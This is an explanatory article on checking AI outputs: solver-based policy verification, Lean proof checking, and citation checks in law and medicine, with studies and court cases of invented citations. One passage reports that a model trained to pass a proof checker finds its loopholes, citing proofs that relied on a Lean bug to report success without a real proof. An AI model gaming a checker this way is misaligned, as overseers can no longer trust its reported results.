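1. Split the exchange into a premise (Maya has 14 months of service) and a claim (she qualifies).
2. Translate both into the vocabulary of the stored rule, *qualifies if and only if months ≥ 12*. The premise becomes *months = 14* and the claim becomes *qualifies*.
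3. Have the solver look for values that satisfy the rule and the premise but make the claim false. There are none, because the rule makes everyone with 14 months qualify.
4. Return "valid".

If the chatbot had answered no, the solver would have found no values that make the claim true, and the verdict would have been "contradicted". If Maya had said only that she joined last year, her length of service could have been 8 months or 15, so the verdict would have been "undetermined", and the solver could have displayed both cases.

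Now suppose the model that translated the policy into the stored rule turned "at least 12" into "more than 12". Sam has exactly 12 months of service, and the chatbot tells him he doesn't qualify. The solver returns "valid", because this answer follows from *qualifies if and only if months > 12*, but Sam loses leave he is entitled to. Testing can easily miss the mistake unless it includes an employee with exactly 12 months, because employees with 6 or 18 months get the same answer under both rules.

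### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about written policies. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon, describe its design and test it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The service first builds a policy model, which is a list of variables and logical rules. A language model translates the document into these piece by piece, and the service sends any malformed rules back to the language model for repair. The service then merges variables that mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which is a lot for anyone to review.

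The service helps the customer check this draft. It flags contradictory rules and unused variables, and it displays each rule in template English ("if ... then ...") for people who don't read logic. It also uses a solver to generate test cases and shows the outcome of each under the rules. An HR manager who saw "12 months of service, does not qualify" could spot the error in Sam's case at once.

When the chatbot gives an answer, three language models separately translate it into the policy model's vocabulary. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so differences in notation don't matter. By default, the service returns a verdict on a claim only if all three agree, and otherwise it reports an ambiguous translation. This check can catch errors in translating the answer, but not errors in the policy model. If the policy model contains "more than 12 months", the service will still return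 "valid" for the chatbot's reply to Sam, even if all three translations are perfect.

In one example, the solver caught a wrong answer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Without credits, she would pay (0.75 × $50 × 0.6 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which is more than she has. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of value, though using them caps the discount at 25%. With 15 credits, she pays $35.34. The solver found this case and did not confirm the chatbot's answer.

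Amazon's main figure is a "soundness" above 99%. This is a measured rate, unlike the logical property of the same name, which allows no exceptions. An and colleagues define it as

1 − (incorrect approvals ÷ all decisions)

The test of the service used 563 question-and-answer pairs based on 59 policy documents and ran each pair three times. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were on correct answers and 558 were on answers that should not pass. No human had vetted the policy models. The table compares the service with language models asked to judge the answers directly.

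| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

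The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. The soundness figure counts all decisions, so a checker can raise it by approving fewer answers, and one that approved none would score 100%. The last column is more useful to a customer who has received a "valid" verdict, because it covers only approved answers. The service has a small advantage over the judges on this measure, with about one approval in 18 wrong, compared with about one in 13 or 14.

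The last column, however, depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and a third of the test answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong. The other rates might not stay the same, because An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different.

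Vetting seems to help more than repeated translation. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of human work raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test contained only 18 answers that should have failed, so the true rate of wrong approvals among such answers could still be as high as about 15%. Part of the work was resolving ambiguities in the airline's text. The policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it's unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight still qualifies. A general rule also denies refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, although a later passage makes an exception for passengers denied boarding. The service found that contradiction and listed both rules.

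### Checking reasoning without a ready-made policy

Amazon's service needs a formalized policy before anyone asks a question. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) collects premises while checking a model's written reasoning step by step. If a step doesn't follow from what the program has already accepted, a language model proposes a premise from the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tests whether the step follows with that premise added. The program marks a step as contradictory if it conflicts with earlier statements, ungrounded if no suitable premise is found, and untranslatable if it can't be expressed in logic. Another language model can then judge whether the premises are acceptable.

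In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, and a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" needs the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. They add that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, but the two are consistent, since someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. By their own definitions the step is ungrounded, and a contradiction would require a further premise, that Charlie is at least 17. This small error shows how easily people misjudge what a formula rules out.

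They tested the method on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024:

| Questions | Correct answers overall | Reasoning that passed every check | Correct answers when the reasoning passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |

Passing the check is strong evidence that a puzzle answer is correct, since the premises are short and explicit. It is very weak evidence for the biomedical answers, where the error rate only falls from 18.6% to 15.7%. False premises and mistranslations are more likely with a research abstract than with a puzzle.

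Many sentences have no good translation into logic. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts claims before checking them. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to a solver, while vague, probabilistic and common-sense claims go to a panel of language-model judges. For each claim sent to the solver, a model writes three formulas, and the program accepts a translation only if most of them are logically equivalent. If a claim contradicts the context, the solver finds a minimal set of conditions whose removal would resolve the conflict, and the model uses this set to revise its answer.

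Both routes contribute to the results. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, VERGE scored 30.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The score fell to 15.2% when Singh and colleagues forced every claim into logic, and to 13.2% when they removed the solver. On logic-grid puzzles, removing the solver lowered the score from 91.0% to 70.2%. The approach also needs a model that can translate claims into logic well, since only about 30% of the formulas from a smaller 20-billion-parameter model were syntactically valid. These scores measure final answers, so they don't measure how often a claim marked as proved is false.

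VERGE's acceptance rule could mislead a user. A claim scores 1.0 if the solver proves it and 0.9 if the judges support it, and the program accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.75 and its claims are consistent with one another. An answer could therefore pass with a score of 0.9 even if the solver proved none of its claims. Singh and colleagues themselves warn about "verified hallucinations", in which the solver correctly proves a formula that misstates the claim.

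### HAIMEDA and damage reports

A report on a broken medical device contains few conclusions that follow from rules, but many details that must match the case file. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) built HAIMEDA, a system for writing such reports, and describe it in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*. They worked with a sworn expert witness in Germany, whose duty of confidentiality requires all data to stay on local machines. They fine-tuned a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, on 899 of his past reports.

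Before the model writes, a logical check tests whether the input is sufficient. A damage narrative requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or the device's category, a damage description and the party involved. After the model writes a draft, the program compares it with the input to find omissions and unsupported additions. Dates, numbers and identifiers must match exactly, except in format. For example, the program accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03" but flags "BF-1HTJO" where the file has "BF-1HTJ0", which ends in a zero. It scores free text by similarity to the source, which gives an estimate rather than proof that the source supports the text.

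To test HAIMEDA, Sigloch and Benzmüller altered values, inserted plausible false statements and removed important information, then ran each component 100 times.

| Content checked | Fabrications detected | Omissions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input fields | Not applicable | 100% |
| Structured entities (dates, numbers, identifiers) | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

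The program must first find each entity in the text using hand-written patterns, and it can't compare an identifier that none of them match. This helps explain why an exact comparison scored only 83%. Free text is harder because a plausible fabrication can closely resemble the true statement. Sigloch and Benzmüller's main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how many correct details the expert would have to recheck.

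The expert completed three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. Total working time was 30% lower with HAIMEDA, although final review took twice as long. Six reports by one person are too few to establish how much time it saves, and the study did not test whether he became too willing to accept the drafts.

### Why proof checkers work so well in mathematics

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because its definitions are exact, its premises are few and agreed, and its theorems do not depend on facts about a patient or a contract. A mathematician can therefore get a reliable proof from a very unreliable generator. If 999 of a model's 1,000 proofs are flawed, the checker rejects those, and the remaining proof is as good as one from a generator that never errs, because the checker examines only the steps.

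When a checker sometimes approves wrong answers, repeated attempts make it more likely that one will pass. Amazon's service approved about 1.8% of the wrong answers in its test. If a chatbot submitted ten wrong answers to the same question, and each had an independent 1.8% chance of approval, the chance that at least one passed would be about 17%. This matters because Amazon also uses the verdicts to make chatbots revise their answers until they pass. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%, but An and colleagues didn't have people check all of those approvals.

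A model trained to pass a proof checker will also find the checker's loopholes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of the proof checker Lean that let one command report success even though no proof had passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

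A proof checker can verify proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, a mathematician named Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note. A computer can check the code, so people need to examine only the statement and the definitions it uses.

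Formalizing a human proof can lead to corrections. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, had AI agents write 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to check a theorem behind a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. The formalization corrected side conditions and error bounds in the published proof.

### What people still had to judge

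In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof, checked in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is well defined. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was whether the proved theorem was the one OpenAI had announced.

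In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. If the committee had looked only at the checker's result, it would have accepted a theorem weaker than the announced result. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

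The same question came up with the invariant subspace problem. An operator transforms each vector in a space into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof, found by an internal Claude model, that the answer is no.

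*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from its source and passed it through three checkers. The auditors also expanded every definition in the statement to see what it covered. The word "Hilbert" was essential because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already constructed counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces in the 1980s. A statement about Banach spaces would also have passed the checkers, but it would not have been new. The word "closed" was needed to make the statement true, and Lean rejected the proof when the auditors deleted that condition.

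People usually notice a mistake that makes a statement false, because nobody can prove the result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and any attempted proof will fail. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement can still be proved and the checker will accept the proof.

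Contradictory assumptions are the extreme case, since any conclusion follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a competition problem whose formal version assumed something impossible, so a prover could "solve" it without doing the mathematics. Their automatic tools certified 398 defects across five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, although some of these defects are in copies of the same problem. To guard against contradictory assumptions, Amazon's service tests whether the premises contradict the policy before it considers the "valid" verdict.

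The theorem checked in Lean is sometimes not the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. Reading the statement can also be laborious. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another company's AI system proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

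Proof checkers cannot determine who deserves credit for a proof. Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that its Yang–Mills construction builds on. An earlier OpenAI proof, about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, led to disputes over both credit and the formal statement.

### Which claims in medicine, law and finance can be formalized

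A claim suits a solver if its terms have agreed definitions, the rule is explicit and someone can supply the relevant facts. Professional documents usually mix such claims with others that need judgement:

| Field | A solver can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether a dose exceeds the limit for a recorded weight, or a patient meets a trial's numerical entry criteria | Whether the symptoms fit the diagnosis, or the benefit justifies the risk |
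| Law | Whether a filing met a fixed deadline, or an income falls within a tax band | Whether a delay was "reasonable", or a precedent applies to new facts |
| Finance | Whether a debt ratio breaches a loan's limit, or an applicant meets a lender's written criteria | Whether a valuation is fair, or a forecast is realistic |

The left column covers less in practice than it appears to. Tax statutes are among the most rule-like areas of law, yet VeriCoT could validate only 15% of the reasoning about them. Terms such as "income" and "dependant" have legal definitions with many exceptions, and a translator can drop an exception as easily as change "at least" to "more than". Lawyers and doctors have to resolve any remaining ambiguity before a programmer can write the rule, which takes time but also forces an organization to decide what its policy means.

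A solver can reach a false conclusion from a correct rule if its inputs are wrong. If a model copies a child's recorded weight of 14 kg as 24 kg, the solver can validly prove that an excessive dose is within the limit. A HAIMEDA-style comparison with the record might catch the copying error, but not a weight that a nurse entered wrongly. The solver also doesn't check claims that the first step failed to extract from the answer.

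An error in a stored rule affects every later verdict, so vetting is most worthwhile for a policy that a company applies thousands of times. The vetting should include cases exactly at each threshold, and someone who knows the policy should decide the expected answers without looking at the formal rule. For a one-off legal opinion, formalizing the relevant law may take longer than having a second lawyer read the opinion.

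How an interface displays verification results also matters. A solver might be able to prove only that the dose in a discharge letter is within its limit. A single "verified" label on the whole letter would also cover the diagnosis, which the solver never tested. Singh and colleagues recommend that interfaces distinguish formally proven claims from those supported only by a panel of models, though they doubt this is enough for users who don't know the difference.

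## Checking citations for existence, wording and support

Many statements in a legal brief or a medical summary rest on a source rather than on a rule that a solver could apply. To check such a statement, someone has to look up the source and check whether it exists, whether any quotation matches its wording, whether it supports the statement, and whether it is still valid. These checks are separate because a writer can misquote a real decision, quote it correctly for a point it doesn't address, or rely on it after a higher court has overruled it.

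| Question | Evidence that settles it | What software can do | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The official report, the court's own file or the journal's site | Look up the name, number, court and year, and flag any mismatch | Deciding whether a mismatch is a typing error or an invention |
| Are the quoted words in it? | The text at the cited page | Search for the exact words | Judging whether a small change alters the meaning, and whose words they are |
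| Does it support the claim? | The passage in context, with the facts and the outcome | Find likely passages and flag doubtful ones | Nearly all of it |
| Is it still good authority? | Later decisions, amendments, retractions or newer guidelines | List later decisions that cite it, with warnings | Judging whether a later decision affects the point at issue |

Citators are programs that trace later decisions. The best known are Shepard's, on the legal database Lexis, and KeyCite, on its rival Westlaw.

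### One invented citation, checked four ways

In a Nebraska divorce appeal, the husband's brief cited "Kennedy v. Kennedy, 27 Neb. App. 510, 934 N.W.2d 57 (2019)". The numbers before the year give the volume and first page in two series of law reports. The brief said the court in that case had reversed a parenting-time order because the order lacked specific findings. The Nebraska Supreme Court looked the case up and reported the results in *Prososki v. Regan*, decided in March 2026.

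They did find a 2019 decision called Kennedy v. Kennedy, but it was an unpublished opinion and didn't match the numbers in the brief. Someone who searched only by name would have found this decision and might have stopped there.

The brief also contained a long quotation from Kennedy that the judges couldn't find in the real opinion or anywhere else in Nebraska case law. The real opinion doesn't support the claim either, since it doesn't discuss parenting time. The brief cited Kennedy again to argue that the law favors joint custody, but Nebraska law favors no particular arrangement.

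The remaining check is whether Kennedy is still good authority. A citator will show no warnings for a case that doesn't exist, and a careless reader could take their absence as a good sign. The real Kennedy opinion is unpublished, and courts often restrict the use of such opinions as precedent.

The judges listed 20 problem citations in the brief. Four were to fictitious cases, six had incorrect citation details, and the other ten were to real cases, statutes or court rules. Fifteen of the 20 came with fictitious quotations, so searching for the exact quoted words would have exposed far more of them than checking whether each case existed. Two would have passed both checks, because they were real cases with no invented quotation, but they didn't support the claim.

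An exact search also catches changes that a looser comparison might miss. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) examines a government lawyer's AI-drafted brief line by line. The brief quoted an earlier decision as holding that a court's review "is limited" to the record before the agency. The opinion says "typically limited", in a sentence that goes on to explain why environmental cases are different. Most of the words match, but the brief omitted the one that allowed for exceptions. The brief also cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295, an error a program could easily have flagged.

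The judge noted that the brief's legal contentions were valid, although it supported them with invented quotations and holdings. A lawyer who knows the law well may read such a brief and find nothing wrong, because a legal statement can be correct even if the cited case doesn't support it.

### False citations that spread

The first high-profile case of this kind was Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also generated, and these contained more false citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The copies could not show that the decisions existed because they came from the same program as the citations, so checking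 that a citation exists requires a source the model didn't write.

Even a legal database can briefly contain a fake case. The judge in Mata attached one of the invented opinions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his own decision as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis then both loaded the full text of the fake case and added links to the citations inside it. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image of it. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation numbers. Looking up a citation number is therefore no safer than looking up a case name, and the checker has to confirm that the two belong together.

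A false citation can also end up in a judge's ruling. Land (2026), writing for the Supreme Court of Georgia in *Payne v. State*, describes a murder case in which a prosecutor used AI to draft her briefs and a proposed order denying the defendant a new trial, and did not verify the citations. The trial court issued an order, largely her draft, with several citations to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the point. Anyone reading the signed order would have had good reason to trust those citations. The Supreme Court vacated the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared.

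### Why 2,184 cases is not an error rate

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the two earliest totals in the table below. The May 2026 total is from Charlotin's page, and the October total is from a review of the database by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

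| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list is still growing quickly, but between these dates the pace did not increase after December 2025. We can't tell from this whether AI-assisted filings have become more or less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% contain an invented citation. If they file 40,000 the next year and 0.5% contain one, the number of bad briefs doubles from 100 to 200, although the risk per brief halves.

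The list also depends on someone noticing the false citation, the court writing about it, and Charlotin learning of the decision. If opponents checked citations more carefully, the list would grow even if the filings stayed the same. The count also varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

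According to Vaquill, 885 of the database's 1,492 American entries in October involved people representing themselves. Lawyers appeared in 587, and the database records a professional sanction in only 116 of those. In 466 of the lawyers' cases, it lists the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

Sometimes nobody establishes whether AI produced a fictitious citation. In State v. Smith, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how they got there, but she said she had not used generative AI to write that section. The court struck the citations and the related arguments and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the citations came from. Her denial doesn't rule out AI, since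 the citations could have come from someone else's notes or from an AI tool she didn't recognize as one.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker of AI incidents nevertheless listed the case and named "generative artificial intelligence" as the system responsible. The tracker's rules exclude decisions that don't establish where a false citation came from. Its published method includes a check in which a model must quote the document exactly, but it's unclear whether this entry went through that check. The entry is itself an error of support, because the source exists and the tracker accurately summarized the lawyer's denial, but the source doesn't justify the classification.

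Where a false citation came from matters to anyone using these cases to measure how often language models fail, but not to a reader checking a brief.

### Citations to a trial record

A legal database can't be used to check a brief's claims about what a witness said at trial. A defense lawyer appealing a murder conviction in New Mexico gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. He signed and filed the result without verifying it.

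The brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them supposedly police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarizes the court's order, adds that the brief attributed false testimony to three real people, including statements about threats from the defendant. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions. In September 2026 the justices held the lawyer in contempt, fined him $5,000 and struck all the briefs in the appeal.

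The four questions still apply to a trial record, but the evidence is different. A reader can use the list of witnesses to confirm that a person testified, and the transcript to confirm what the person said. The reader then has to compare the passage with the rest of the testimony, because a witness may retract a statement on cross-examination, and check whether the judge struck the testimony or told the jury to ignore it. The official transcript is the right source for these checks, since a computer-generated one can contain errors.

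Comparing the names in the brief with the witness list would have exposed the four invented witnesses in minutes. That check would have missed the false statements attributed to real witnesses, and finding those required reading the transcript.

### A correction that made the error harder to find

Deleting an invented quotation does not necessarily remove the false claim. In January 2026 the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with an AI tool. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge's order of July 1, sets out the sequence:

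1. On January 22 the plaintiffs filed the brief.
2. On January 27 the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.
3. On January 28 the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.
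4. The defendants listed the misrepresentations that remained. On January 29 the lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

One of the remaining citations was to Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp., a real Delaware decision. The corrected brief cited it for the claim that fiduciaries, the people who manage a company on behalf of others, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the company's. That claim does not appear in Perconti, which concerns the use of company money for someone's personal benefit.

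Before the correction, a program could have searched each opinion for the quoted words and reported them missing. The correction removed the quotation marks that would have triggered that search. Because the cases existed, only someone who opened them could then find the error. The same edit to the Nebraska brief would have hidden most of its invented quotations from an exact-word search.

The July order required the lawyer to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and to say whether he had personally reviewed the opinions at the time. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer had handed the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Brinsa also reports that in November the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and spared his firm. In December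 2025, an Oregon court had dealt with lawyers who similarly deleted fake cases but left the statements of law in place. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup.

### What retrieval fixes

Many products now fetch documents before the model answers. When a lawyer asks a question, a search program picks out the best-matching passages from a collection of decisions. The product adds those passages to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them.

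This makes invented cases much less likely because the model can copy the correct name and number from the prompt and depends less on its imperfect memory of the training text. The product can also block links to documents that aren't in its collection.

Support is a harder problem, because the search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a passage can match closely without answering it. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit when the tenant reports damage late. The search finds a decision containing the sentence "a landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant reports damage late". But the judge is describing the landlord's argument, which she rejects two pages later. If the search returns only the first passage, the model may well answer yes and cite the case. That citation would pass checks for existence and wording, even though the court decided the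 opposite.

Retrieval can also return an overruled decision. If it returns nothing useful, the model may rely on what it learned in training. A model can still invent things when it has documents to work from, as happened to the New Mexico lawyer, who had supplied the trial materials himself.

### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known test of these products is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), whose title refers to the vendors' marketing. In 2024 the researchers put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI and to two products from the same company, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4, a general model, without retrieval. The questions covered ordinary research, recent changes in the law and simple facts about cases, and some contained a false premise.

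The researchers graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether the cited sources supported it. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without proper citations as incomplete.

| System (2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
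| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but it gave a complete and accurate answer to only about one question in five. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which is some evidence that retrieval helps. However, the products may also have differed from GPT-4 in their models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

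Some of the errors were basic. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in Obergefell, the decision that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States. When asked why she dissented, Ask Practical Law AI answered as though she had and added further false information. The Westlaw product attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that does not appear in them.

The range of 17% to 33% is still widely quoted, but it describes products from 2024 and questions that the researchers had partly chosen to be difficult. A lawyer with routine questions might have seen fewer errors. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal products, ChatGPT with web search and a group of lawyers on about 200 research questions. The four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was source quality,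 on which they averaged about six points more. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part, so the results don't show how much the products in the earlier test have improved.

Specialist tools have continued to appear in court decisions. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", according to Vaquill. Of the 117 lawyers' cases in Charlotin's database that named a tool, roughly 30 to 40 named one sold to lawyers. Comparing the products' reliability from these counts would require knowing how many lawyers use each one.

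### Medical answers and their sources

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tests whether medical answers are supported by the sources they cite. Its program, SourceCheckup, asks a chatbot a medical question and requests sources. It then splits the answer into separate statements and downloads the cited pages, and a language model judges whether the pages support each statement. The study covered 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

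Depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If each answer had five statements and each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only about 17% of answers would be fully supported. The actual share was over half, so the unsupported statements seem to have been concentrated in certain answers.

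A statement can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. For example, a chatbot might state a correct dose but link to a page that describes only the drug's side effects. That is less dangerous than a wrong dose, but a doctor who follows the link can't tell whether the dose is right. The program's verdicts matched the consensus of a panel of doctors in 88% of cases, so it is useful for finding statements to check but not for confirming that they are supported.

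Models without search still invent references. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and looked up all 176 references. Thirty-five (20%) did not exist, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. GPT-4o invented only 6% of the references on major depression, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, two conditions with much less published research.

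Many of the invented references included a DOI, a code that leads to a paper's official page. About two thirds of these codes led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A program that tested only whether the link worked would have accepted these references. The program also needs to compare the title and authors on the page with those in the reference, just as a lawyer has to match a case's name with its number.

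Invented references also get past peer review. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found about 100 invented references in some 50 of them, which is about 1% of the papers and a far smaller share of the references. Like Charlotin's total, this count includes only what the checkers found, but here we know how many papers were searched.

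### Clinical notes and summaries

AI tools now draft notes from recordings of consultations and summarize hospital records. These documents seldom contain formal citations, but every sentence has an implied source in the recording or hospital record. Reviewers have to check each statement against that source to find inventions, and then go through the source to find anything important that was left out.

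For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 AI-written notes of primary-care consultations against the transcripts for unsupported statements and omissions. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% had no basis in the consultation. Of the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% contained something that should have been in the note but was missing. Several of the researchers worked for a company that makes an AI note-writing tool.

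The clinicians also judged that 84 of the invented sentences (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%) could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions therefore made up over three quarters of the serious errors, and a doctor who only verified each sentence in the notes would have missed them. These totals cover 18 experiments with different instructions, and the later versions made fewer errors than the early ones.

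Doctors make such errors too, so AI-written notes should be compared with notes written by doctors. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared the two for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers who did not know which was which rated their overall quality about the same, but the AI-written summaries averaged 2.9 errors each, and the doctors' averaged 1.8.

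Doctors seldom have time to check a summary against a long hospital record, but software can do part of the checking. VeriFact, described by Chung and colleagues in 2025, splits a summary into simple statements, retrieves the relevant parts of the patient's record and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. It agreed with a consensus of clinicians on up to 92.7% of statements, higher than the agreement between individual clinicians. But it checks only statements in the summary, so it can't detect an allergy that the summary leaves out.

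## Recomputing figures and calculations

A citation check can confirm that a company's annual report gives revenue of $842.6 million, but not that the operating margin is 13.1% if the model calculated that percentage and the report doesn't state it. Someone has to recompute such figures, including a patient's estimated kidney function, from the original inputs by an independent method.

### What makes a recomputation independent

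The checker takes the inputs from the original document, not from the model's answer, and chooses the formula before reading the model's working. A different person or program then does the calculation. Retyping the model's numbers into a spreadsheet tests only the arithmetic.

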